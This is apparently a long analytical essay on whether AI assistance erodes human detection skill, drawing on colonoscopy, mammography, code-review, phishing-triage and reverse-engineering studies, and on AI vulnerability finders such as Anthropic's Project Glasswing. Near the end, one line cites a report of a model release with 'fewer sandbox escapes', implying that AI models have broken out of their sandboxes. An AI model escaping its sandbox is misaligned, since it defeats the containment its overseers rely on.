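A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the same data, doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. It suggests that AI draws attention to trivial polyps at the expense of dangerous ones, which would be a problem while the tool is on, not a loss of skill. But an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp, so the difference may mean that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI, despite the matching. If so, the comparison of adenoma rates is less reliable too.

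Greater exposure to AI doesn't explain the larger decline in Poland. Norway's experienced doctors each did more than four times as many AI-assisted examinations as the Polish doctors and showed less decline. They also gained nothing from the AI while using it. They may have paid it little attention, and so had little opportunity to become dependent on it. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found the sound alerts disturbing and the false marks tiring.

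Neither study included doctors who never used AI, so changes over time could be mistaken for effects of AI. This matters most for the inexperienced group in Norway, whose last phase came about 17 months after the first on average. Doctors at that stage would normally improve in that time, so an unchanged detection rate could mean that AI had no lasting effect, or that it cancelled out some of the improvement they would otherwise have made.

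The patients also changed. In the last phase, the inexperienced doctors' patients were older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which was associated with a low polyp rate in this study. Both changes would raise the detection rate and could hide a loss of skill. Fewer of the experienced doctors' patients had come for follow-up of earlier polyps, and polyps are common in such patients. The change in reasons for examination would by itself have lowered these doctors' detection rate by about 0.6 points, roughly half of their small decline. The odds ratios for the last phase adjust for differences between doctors but not between patients.

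The two results also conflict less sharply than "deskilling" and "no deskilling" suggest. For Norway's experienced doctors, the lower limit of the odds ratio, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. A six-point fall like Poland's is therefore unlikely there, but the study could easily have missed a fall of three or four points. If AI had affected both groups of doctors equally, odds ratios as far apart as 0.69 and 0.93 would still occur by chance about one time in 14. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the Polish finding.

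### Lost skill, lower effort or different patients

Even if the drop in Poland was not due to chance, it could have come from differences in the patients, from doctors trying less hard, or from a loss of skill.

The patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so for age alone to cause the six-point fall in detection, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points. A three-year change in the median doesn't suggest a drop that large, and having more men should have raised the rate. Detection also fell for every recorded reason for examination.

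Unrecorded differences between the earlier and later patients are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the centres introduced AI. The centres used the free capacity to examine people from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with and without it. People from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture. The researchers did not know the reason for referral for 35% of patients in the first period and 40% in the second.

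The New York Times also mentions that the number of examinations nearly doubled, which raises the possibility that doctors were rushed. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the additional ones filled time previously spent on screening, so the doctors' total workload may have grown far less than that count. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Such a record would have helped to show whether they were rushed.

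Budzyń and colleagues also did not separate skill from effort. Their preferred explanation is that regular users become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without AI. This describes doctors who can still find adenomas but don't look as hard. They cite one experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, and another in which people detected less in mammograms when they expected AI support. Both concern how people search when they have or expect help, so they support lower effort more than lost ability.

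Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over so short a period for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, they probably didn't forget how to recognise an adenoma after about 40 examinations with AI. A change in habits could happen much faster, and could probably be reversed faster too. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully may need only a reminder or a different routine, while one who no longer recognises a flat, pale adenoma needs training.

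In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose another possibility, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on something else. An endoscopist who leaves the spotting to AI might spend more time exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which polyps matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the tool fails or misleads them. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure whether the other parts of the job improved. The Polish figures for advanced adenomas are compatible with the idea, but the numbers are far too small to support it.

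In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues' letter, three of the Polish study's researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials with proper controls. That description is fair because, although unaided detection probably did fall at those centres, the study doesn't show that the doctors had lost the ability to detect adenomas.

### People who learn with the tool

Analysts who start out with an AI tool may never build the skills that veterans can fall back on. The best test of this comes from programming. In an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before, and randomly chose which of them could use an AI assistant. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* reports that programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz shortly afterwards, compared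 with 67% for those without it. The programmers with the assistant finished the tasks only slightly faster, and that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to an analyst's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes, so they got more practice at debugging. Among programmers with AI, those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions did much better than those who let it write the code. However, they chose how to use it, so the more able or curious programmers may simply have asked more questions.

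This experiment measured how much people learned in a single session. None of them had known the library beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose. The quiz also came too soon to show whether the gap would last, and a programmer who kept using the library might catch up within weeks.

Practice makes people better at searching when they decide where to look, commit to a judgement and then find out whether they were right. Ordinary colonoscopy gives doctors only part of that feedback. A laboratory identifies the polyps they remove, but nobody tells them about the ones they miss unless one turns into cancer years later. A detection tool could supply some of the missing feedback. If a doctor inspects a stretch of bowel, sees nothing, and the software then marks a flat adenoma, the doctor learns what that kind of adenoma looks like. If the mark appears first, the doctor gets the answer without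 having tried to find it.

Some evidence suggests that tools can teach. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The comparison was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so differences in talent or teaching could easily have produced the result. Okumura's stronger detectors continued to improve, which also suggests that tools can teach. The weaker ones did not improve without AI, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling* suggests that they may need structured feedback or targeted teaching as well as the software.

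Pedersen's study of inexperienced doctors was less encouraging. The doctors found noticeably more polyps with AI, and the researchers expected the gain to last after they removed it, but it did not. The doctors had learned little from the software that they could use without it.

Better results with a tool are often mistaken for learning. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight radiology residents score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays: 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI always visible. The residents made smaller errors with AI and agreed with one another more, and they resisted the AI's larger mistakes. Savardi and colleagues present this as evidence that AI is useful for training. But they did not test the residents without AI afterwards, so the study does not show whether the residents had learned to score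 X-rays or only to use the tool.

Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal about the Polish study, worry that trainees will watch for the software's marks instead of learning to search. The software doesn't warn trainees when they leave part of the bowel unexposed or withdraw the camera too quickly, and those habits separate good endoscopists from poor ones. A junior analyst is in much the same position. The analyst may learn something useful from a finder's report that shows flaws they overlooked in code they have already audited, but they would need other feedback to learn to find the flaws that the finder also missed.

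## Evidence from code review and security work

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on people who examine code than on people who read medical images. No published experiment appears to have measured how often professional analysts catch software flaws that an AI vulnerability finder missed, or tested analysts' unaided skill before and after they used one. The closest evidence comes from developers who reviewed code with planted faults, and from security analysts who could see an AI system's verdicts while they sorted suspicious emails.

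### What developers catch without a tool

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of whom worked in software, to review a change to a program that manages employees' holidays. They did not mention security. One version of the change had a SQL injection flaw, meaning that the program pasted outside text straight into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. The other version accepted a quantity without checking its range, so a user could gain something by entering a negative number.

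| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after a warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

Both flaws come from a failure to check input, but SQL injection has a familiar pattern that developers learn from textbooks. With the unchecked quantity, as with the missing ownership check in the invoice program, no line looks dangerous, and the reviewer has to think about what the program's owner would want. Two-thirds of the reviewers who had this version never found the flaw, even after the researchers told them that the code contained a vulnerability.

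In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) then tested whether developers miss flaws because they aren't looking for them. They planted two flaws in a piece of Java code, which exposed sensitive data in an error message and protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the exposed data | Found the weak password protection |
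|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The same, with a checklist fitted to this code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

A short instruction made a large difference, and the checklists had no clear additional benefit. Many developers evidently knew enough to find the flaws but were focused on other things. One who missed the weak password protection explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." People who use a vulnerability finder have much more reason to assume this.

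A finder's report could also have the opposite effect by reminding people to think about security. Researchers who compared reviewers who had a finder with reviewers who had no security instructions would attribute the reminder's effect to the finder, so both groups need the same instruction to look for vulnerabilities.

These reviewers were mostly general developers who volunteered online, so security analysts would presumably do better. An older experiment that Braz and colleagues cite is a little closer to analysts' work. Researchers hired 30 developers to review the security of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, much as radiologists who call back more women for further tests catch more cancers.

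### Reviewing code with ChatGPT's comments

The experiment most like the mammography studies was on ordinary code review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults across 12 versions of small programs, such as a to-do list and a noughts-and-crosses game. Twenty-nine developers with professional experience then completed 72 reviews of the programs.

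Developers wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments. For the rest, they started from a review that identified every planted fault. The researchers wrote these complete reviews, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told the developers that software had produced them.

| | No tool | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
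|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that drew a comment, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average, and the final reviews by developers who started from them included 50%. If the developers kept every fault ChatGPT identified, they found only about 14% of those it missed. If they kept four-fifths of the faults it identified, they found about 28% of those it missed.

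Developers working alone also found 50% of the faults overall. If they did as badly on the faults ChatGPT missed as the developers who had its review, they must have found at least 80% of the faults it named. That is possible, since some faults are easy for everyone, but it would mean that ChatGPT mostly told developers what they would have noticed anyway. If they found less than 80%, ChatGPT's review made the developers who had it worse at finding the faults it missed. This arithmetic is rough because it mixes averages with medians.

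Tufano and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that seeing the review first biased the developers' search. A direct test would compare how often developers in each group found the faults that ChatGPT had missed, but they did not report this. Another researcher could probably make the comparison from their published data, though it would rest on few cases. The odds of finding a planted fault were almost the same with and without ChatGPT's review, but the estimate is uncertain, and the review's true effect could be anything from about halving the odds to about doubling them.

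The additional issues that developers reported with ChatGPT were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided developers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT raised averaged 1.6. The two raters agreed only modestly. ChatGPT also missed some serious faults, including one in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

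Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of the issues ChatGPT identified, although the reported averages of 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8 give 81%. The issues were largely valid, so keeping them was not in itself a mistake.

Individual developers commented on about as many lines with ChatGPT's review as without it, but different developers chose more of the same lines. In one program, three developers working without the review raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, while three who started from it raised three such issues. A second reviewer is most useful when they look where the first did not, so giving both the same report removes some of that benefit.

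The experiment leaves much uncertain about vulnerability finders. About two-thirds of the planted faults in the Python programs and more than three-quarters of those in the Java programs made the code harder to maintain but didn't change what it did. The largest program had 528 lines. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, which find more faults, and the faults they miss may be ones that few people would find either. Reviewers may well still tend to look where a report directs them, but the 50% figures cannot be applied to a 2026 finder.

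Developers may prefer the kind of AI assistance that narrows their search. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, had ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar try two AI assistants on real code changes. One summarised the change and pointed out possible problems before the person began. The researchers had the other wait for questions, partly because of Tufano's result. Participants generally preferred the first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but a reviewer who doesn't know the code will also have trouble noticing what a summary left out. The researchers asked about preferences and did not count the faults participants found.

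### Security analysts and wrongly cleared emails

A stronger experiment involved professional security analysts, though it concerned email. Employees report messages they suspect of phishing (tricking the reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file), and analysts separate the dangerous messages from the harmless ones. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an AI agent that makes a first judgement on these reports. Bono works at Microsoft, which developed the agent for its own security products.

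The study randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups, and each analyst judged 25 real emails. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on every email with a short explanation. Another 52 had no AI output and received the emails in random order. The remaining 59 received the emails with those the agent had flagged as suspicious at the top, but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono faked some. Each analyst's 25 emails included one malicious email that the agent appeared to clear and one harmless email that it appeared to flag. Bono told the analysts who saw verdicts that about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of "malicious" ones were correct, which matched the accuracy of the verdicts in their set.

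| Correct decisions | With verdicts | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, agent cleared it | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, agent cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent flagged it | 46% | 52% |

Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. That is about 26 misses among 56 analysts and 9 among 52, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Seeing the verdicts led analysts to catch 35% fewer of these emails than they otherwise would have, which is within the range of the three mammography studies.

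Random assignment makes this better evidence than most of the mammography studies offer. Bono created the staged misses by reversing the agent's verdict on malicious emails it had correctly flagged. Analysts without AI caught these emails about as often as the ones whose verdicts were left unchanged, so the staged misses were no harder to catch.

The staging has drawbacks too. An AI system's real misses are probably harder than average to catch, so analysts would catch fewer of them unaided, and relying on the AI would reduce their detection by less. Each staged miss also came with an explanation of why the email was harmless, adapted from a real explanation for a harmless email. When a vulnerability finder reports nothing about a function, there is no such explanation, and analysts might find the lack of a report less persuasive.

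The order of the emails may also have contributed. Analysts with verdicts saw the cleared emails after the flagged ones, when they may have been tired or in a hurry. The third group saw the same order without verdicts, so its miss rate on these emails could show how much the order mattered, but Bono does not report that rate.

It is less clear that the analysts were wrong to rely on the agent. Of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, analysts who saw its verdicts passed 21 percentage points more than those who did not. Each analyst had 19 of these emails, so the verdicts prevented about four false alarms per analyst and caused about 0.3 extra misses. The experiment awarded four points for catching a malicious email and one for passing a harmless one. By that scoring, the verdicts on emails the agent had cleared gained each analyst about four points and lost them little more than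 one. Relying on the verdicts would do more harm than good only if a missed email did more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which it easily could if it gave an attacker a way into the company.

The analysts seem mainly to have become more willing to call an email harmless. Their ability to tell harmful emails from harmless ones fell by a fairly small amount. On the emails that the agent cleared, the skill score used in the British CAD trial (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.48 without AI and 0.40 with the agent's verdicts. Mammography readers who used software similarly raised their threshold, recalling fewer women whether or not they had cancer.

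The analysts did not defer as much to the agent when it flagged a harmless email. They wrongly agreed with it 54% of the time, while analysts without AI wrongly flagged such emails 48% of the time. Bono concludes that analysts do not simply approve whatever the agent flags. However, each analyst saw only one such email, and the study could have missed an effect of 20 percentage points.

Bono also concludes from the misses that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent clears, since analysts mostly agree with those decisions. Microsoft's product already closes reports of such emails automatically, which accounts for about 83% of the agent's gain in malicious emails caught per minute of analyst time.

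By the study's own figures, the second look seems more useful than that. Suppose the agent misses one malicious email in five, as in the staged queues. Analysts who check only the flagged emails catch 88% of the malicious ones among them, or about 70% of all malicious emails. If they also check the cleared emails and catch 54% of the malicious ones there, the total rises to 81%. Analysts without AI caught 79%. If the analysts with AI verdicts had judged the cleared emails as well as the unaided group did, the total would have been 87%.

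The verdicts therefore lowered detection by about six points, but a manager who compared 81% with 79% would see no loss. The second look may not be worth the time, since it means reading 20 emails to find one miss, and real misses would be harder to spot. But even analysts whom the agent had misled caught more than half of what it missed.

### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied reverse engineering, which is closer to an analyst's search for vulnerabilities. Reverse engineers work out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two programs, with AI help on one of them, chosen at random. The AI could summarise functions, suggest names for them and point out possible vulnerabilities.

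With AI, novices understood the programs at nearly twice their unaided rate and matched the experts. Experts gained almost nothing, and the AI's false statements sometimes harmed their work, particularly when identifying vulnerabilities. The best readers in the British CAD trial also did worse on hard cases when they used software, but they overlooked cancers, most of which the software had not marked, whereas here the AI gave experts false information. A reproducible demonstration would expose many such false statements.

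The researchers mostly recruited people who had already used AI for reverse engineering, and had no measurements from before that use. The comparison may therefore overstate how much the AI helps, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected of colonoscopy trials.

Other recent research on people and AI in security addresses different questions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses 2,299 messages that players sent to an AI assistant during a live hacking contest. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned experiment on whether developers using AI write fixes that pass ordinary tests but leave the vulnerability open. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few experiments have examined how a tool's confidence signals affect the decisions of analysts who handle security alerts.

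### How checking reports displaces searching

Checking a tool's reports also leaves less time to search for vulnerabilities it missed. This problem is severe for people who maintain free software, such as Stenberg at curl, because anyone can use an AI model to produce a vulnerability report in minutes and send it to them, and they may need days to assess it.

Agarwal's filtering procedure eliminated roughly 135 candidate flaws. If maintainers had received these and spent three hours dismissing each one, the work would have taken about 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person. Many people who send reports have no such filter.

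Better tools will reduce the share of false reports, but they may not save maintainers much time, since Stenberg finds that good reports take even longer to assess. Similarly, in Tufano's experiment, developers who had the complete review, with every comment on a planted fault correct, spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who started from scratch. They had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time could be due to chance, but the experiment showed no sign of the saving that people usually expect from such tools.

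In a survey of developers described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 23% said they sometimes saw AI comments with no reply where they felt one was necessary. A team with a backlog of unanswered reports would find it hard to justify sending someone to search code that no tool has flagged. Nobody appears to have measured how much independent searching teams give up for this reason. A company that adopted a vulnerability finder could measure it from its records if analysts had logged their hours before and after.

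### What reviewers say and what their eyes show

Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported, and an eye-tracking experiment gives a reason to treat it with caution. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and showed the same passages without the label to other participants.

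Participants looked at labelled code for longer, though the label made little difference for short, simple passages. It added about 5 seconds to the 15 they otherwise spent on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, to the time they spent on a more complex 25-line passage.

Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers measured thoroughness by how far the eyes jumped between pauses, since short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming. The jumps were the same length with and without the label. Conversely, 20 of the 32 participants said the label had not changed their approach, but they still tended to pay some extra attention to the labelled passages.

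The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra seconds helped. The label also identified who had written the code, whereas a vulnerability finder's report indicates that the code has already been checked. A label that raises suspicion can make reviewers read more closely, and a clean report might make them read less closely. The experiment does show that reviewers are poor judges of how closely they are reading, so an analyst's assurance that they still search unflagged code as carefully as ever is weak evidence that they do.

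### Opinions about fading skill

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 46% of surveyed developers said they were often concerned that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents offered helpful strategies for the other severe problems they reported with AI review, such as imprecise comments, but had none for overreliance. Some interviewees avoided AI agents for review because they feared losing their understanding of the code.

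These answers show that the concern is common, but not how often shallow reviews happen. They also concern people's behaviour while using the tool, so they provide little evidence of lost skill. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) gives an example of people not using security knowledge they still have. Its researchers interviewed software engineers about security and watched them write code with AI assistants. None asked for secure code in their first instruction, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerability in the interview. They tended to leave security until they reviewed the result, which makes that review more important.

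Kholoosi, Le and Babar (2025), in *Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 60 security practitioners from 27 countries, recruited through a freelancing website. Of those who used AI tools to manage vulnerabilities, 69% were satisfied with them. Respondents valued speed and coverage, and complained of false positives and missing context. Users see false positives when they review a tool's findings, but they rarely find out about a flaw that both they and the tool missed unless an attacker or another researcher finds it. Their satisfaction therefore can't reflect how many such flaws there are.

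Some people fear that analysts will lose skill over the longer term, like the testers Sims describes, while others expect them to acquire different skills. Auditing a model's proofs, as Czarniak foresees, would be an expertise of its own. Czarniak's guidance comes from Google, which sells AI security products. Companies that sell such tools benefit if customers believe that analysts' skills will change rather than decline, while firms that sell manual testing or training have the opposite interest.

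Both predictions could come true for the same analyst. Auditing a proof means reading code closely and judging whether an attack really works, so an analyst who does it every day should stay good at confirming flaws, and may get better. But because the model's report already identifies the location and the suspected flaw, auditing gives the analyst little practice at reading unflagged code and noticing missing checks.

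## Where mammograms and code differ

Mammography is a good guide to vulnerability finding only if the two jobs are alike in the ways that affect how people use a tool. Some of the differences should make analysts more likely than radiologists to overlook what a tool missed, and others less likely.

### A search without an end

Readers in Taib's study took about half a minute over each mammogram. That is long enough to look over the whole image, so skipping the unmarked parts saves only seconds. An analyst can't read every line of a web browser's code and has to choose which parts to read, and a finder's report offers an easy way to choose. Analysts are therefore probably more strongly drawn to flagged code than mammogram readers are to marked areas.

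The size of a codebase also limits how many detections one analyst can lose by relying on a tool. Taib's readers, working alone, caught most of the cancers that the AI missed, so they had many detections to lose. An analyst who audits a large program without a tool might find only 5% of the flaws a tool would miss, because they would never open most of the files. If reliance on the tool halves that share, the analyst misses another 2.5 of every 100 such flaws.

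Many people may search the same code over the years. In a hypothetical example, 20 analysts each have an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, which gives a 64% chance that at least one of them finds it. If each analyst's chance falls to 2.5%, the combined chance falls to 40%. For widely used software, a small drop in each analyst's chance could therefore become a large drop in the chance that anyone finds the flaw.

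### Misses that nobody counts

A cancer that screening missed is usually found within a few years, so researchers can count misses and hospitals can test their software on cases with known outcomes. There is no comparable record of missed vulnerabilities in code. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) rate AI systems by the share of their reports that prove correct, because "the vulnerabilities that a system misses in real software are unknown".

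An analyst can't tell how far to trust a finder or whether an update has made it worse, so overreliance is more likely and harder to notice.

Some misses do surface later. According to Lbath and colleagues, people reported severe bugs that had been in code for a decade or more several times as often in 2026 as before. When a newer model finds a flaw in code that an older model searched, it reveals the older model's miss. But this doesn't reveal a weakness that both models share, because the newer model misses the same flaws.

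### What a demonstration proves

A working demonstration of an attack protects analysts from commission errors. In *AI in Vulnerability Discovery*, Cashdollar and Lefton (2026) show a report in which an AI tool gave a flaw in a device's software a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could supposedly insert commands into text that the device would run. Cashdollar saw that the input had to be a whole number, so it could not contain a command. Trying the attack would have exposed the same mistake.

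Demonstrations are less conclusive when the flaw breaks a rule that only the program's owner can state. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real flaw in Graylog, a program for managing log files. Graylog let ordinary users create access tokens, which work like digital keys, for an administrator's account. The request looked normal and returned the usual success message. To recognise the attack, a person has to know that ordinary users may create tokens only for themselves.

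Demonstrating that a reported vulnerability is real doesn't reveal the ones the tool missed. It gives analysts some time to search elsewhere, but if a tool's reports nearly always hold up, analysts may also trust it too much when it reports nothing.

### Steering and rerunning the tool

Radiologists in the CAD studies received a fixed set of marks, whereas analysts can direct a finder and run it again. Eddie Zhang tested several AI tools on an unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses (summarised in PentesterLab, 2026). An agent that ran on its own for almost 12 hours missed the flaw, and leading models found it only some of the time. A model running on a local machine found it every time when a simple program took it through the code file by file.

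Analysts who have their own suspicions about the code should miss fewer vulnerabilities when they can steer the finder. For example, an analyst who thinks of ownership checks can ask it to check that every request has one. This benefit depends on the analyst's intuition, which may weaken with disuse.

Rerunning a finder helps only with flaws that it sometimes catches. Suppose a program has ten flaws. In each run, the finder has a 50% chance of catching each of five flaws and no chance of catching the other five. The first run finds a quarter of the flaws on average. An analyst who assumes that every run will catch a quarter of the remaining flaws would expect about 2.4 to be left after five runs, but the average would be about 5.2. Repeated clean runs can therefore give too much reassurance.

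In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep, which sells code scanners, reports testing other models on an OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each missed it in all eight attempts at the full file. Changing the method helped more than repeating it, as models did much better when Semgrep gave them individual functions.

### Opponents who look for what is left

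Unlike tumours, which grow without regard to screening, attackers look for what defenders have missed. Many attackers can use the same finders as defenders. If defenders fix what those finders report, a skilled attacker has good reason to search where the finders do badly, and may value the remaining flaws more highly. Unskilled attackers are less likely to find those flaws, since they will miss them too if they only run the same finders.

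There is little evidence on how these two effects balance. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and found that attackers had exploited only two. Attackers evidently leave most reported flaws alone, but the count covers flaws that defenders already knew about, so it can't show how often attackers exploit the ones that finders miss.

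Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate, made before AI finders, that other people rediscovered about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, an overlooked flaw could stay harmless for a long time. AI finders should raise the rate for flaws they can detect, but may not change it for the rest.

### What the strongest finders catch

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. By July the total had passed 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). These are Anthropic's own counts, based partly on a survey of partners. KIberblick's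 *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part.

Most of the findings are real flaws, but their severity ratings are less reliable. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical. The gap was wider when the software's maintainers rated the flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. Contractors had agreed with the model far more often in Carlini's smaller sample, but these later figures suggest that its ratings need an independent check.

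By November Anthropic was reporting that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. VulnCheck doubts this, partly because the maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports. The two figures measure different things, because the curl reports came from a newer service that leaves the checking to maintainers, while Anthropic's rate covers findings that security firms had reviewed. Anthropic (2026) also counts a finding as real if someone else had already reported the flaw or if maintainers chose not to fix it. Neither figure measures how many flaws the model missed.

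Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by an independent research group, distinguishes finding a flaw from building an attack that exploits it. On about 15 tests, most of which measure the ability to build attacks, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of high and critical flaws at 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

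Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a hard test because the project's maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI concludes that the model was very capable, perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher, but that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* goes further and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic has since released stronger versions. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the most recent, Mythos 5.2, is better at finding vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic.

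These tools are particularly well suited to finding memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. Such errors often cause a crash, which a finder can detect without knowing what the program is for. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) cites studies at Microsoft and Google that attribute about 70% of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs to memory errors. Finders that catch them reliably would remove a large share of the danger in browsers and operating systems.

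### Flaws that depend on what the owner meant

The Graylog flaw and the missing ownership check in the invoice program are business-logic flaws, which don't cause crashes. According to the security research firm SRLabs, security problems concentrate where software enforces policy, such as in permissions, approvals and payments.

Yang and colleagues collected 132 real flaws of this kind. They removed names and other details that could help a model recognise the software, then gave six AI systems one attempt at each flaw with the source code and one without. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5.

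| AI system | Flaws found without source code | Flaws found with source code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 25% |
| GLM 5.2 | 14% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5% | 7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2% | 8% |
| At least one of the six | 31% | 44% |

A larger budget made little difference on ten difficult flaws, where eight systems succeeded in only 8 of 160 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with four successes in 20. Safeguards blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, and the researchers did not test Mythos or Fable, so the strongest finders of late 2026 may do much better than the results in the table.

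The researchers also restored the identifying details for 20 of the flaws, and the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. Some of the models' apparent skill on well-known software seems to come from prior exposure to it. A company that runs a finder on its own private code can't count on that advantage.

*In Security, a Missed Bug Beats a False Alarm Every Time* (Sinanan-Singh, 2026) reports that in a broader test, the best of 21 leading models missed nearly four in ten of 141 verified vulnerabilities.

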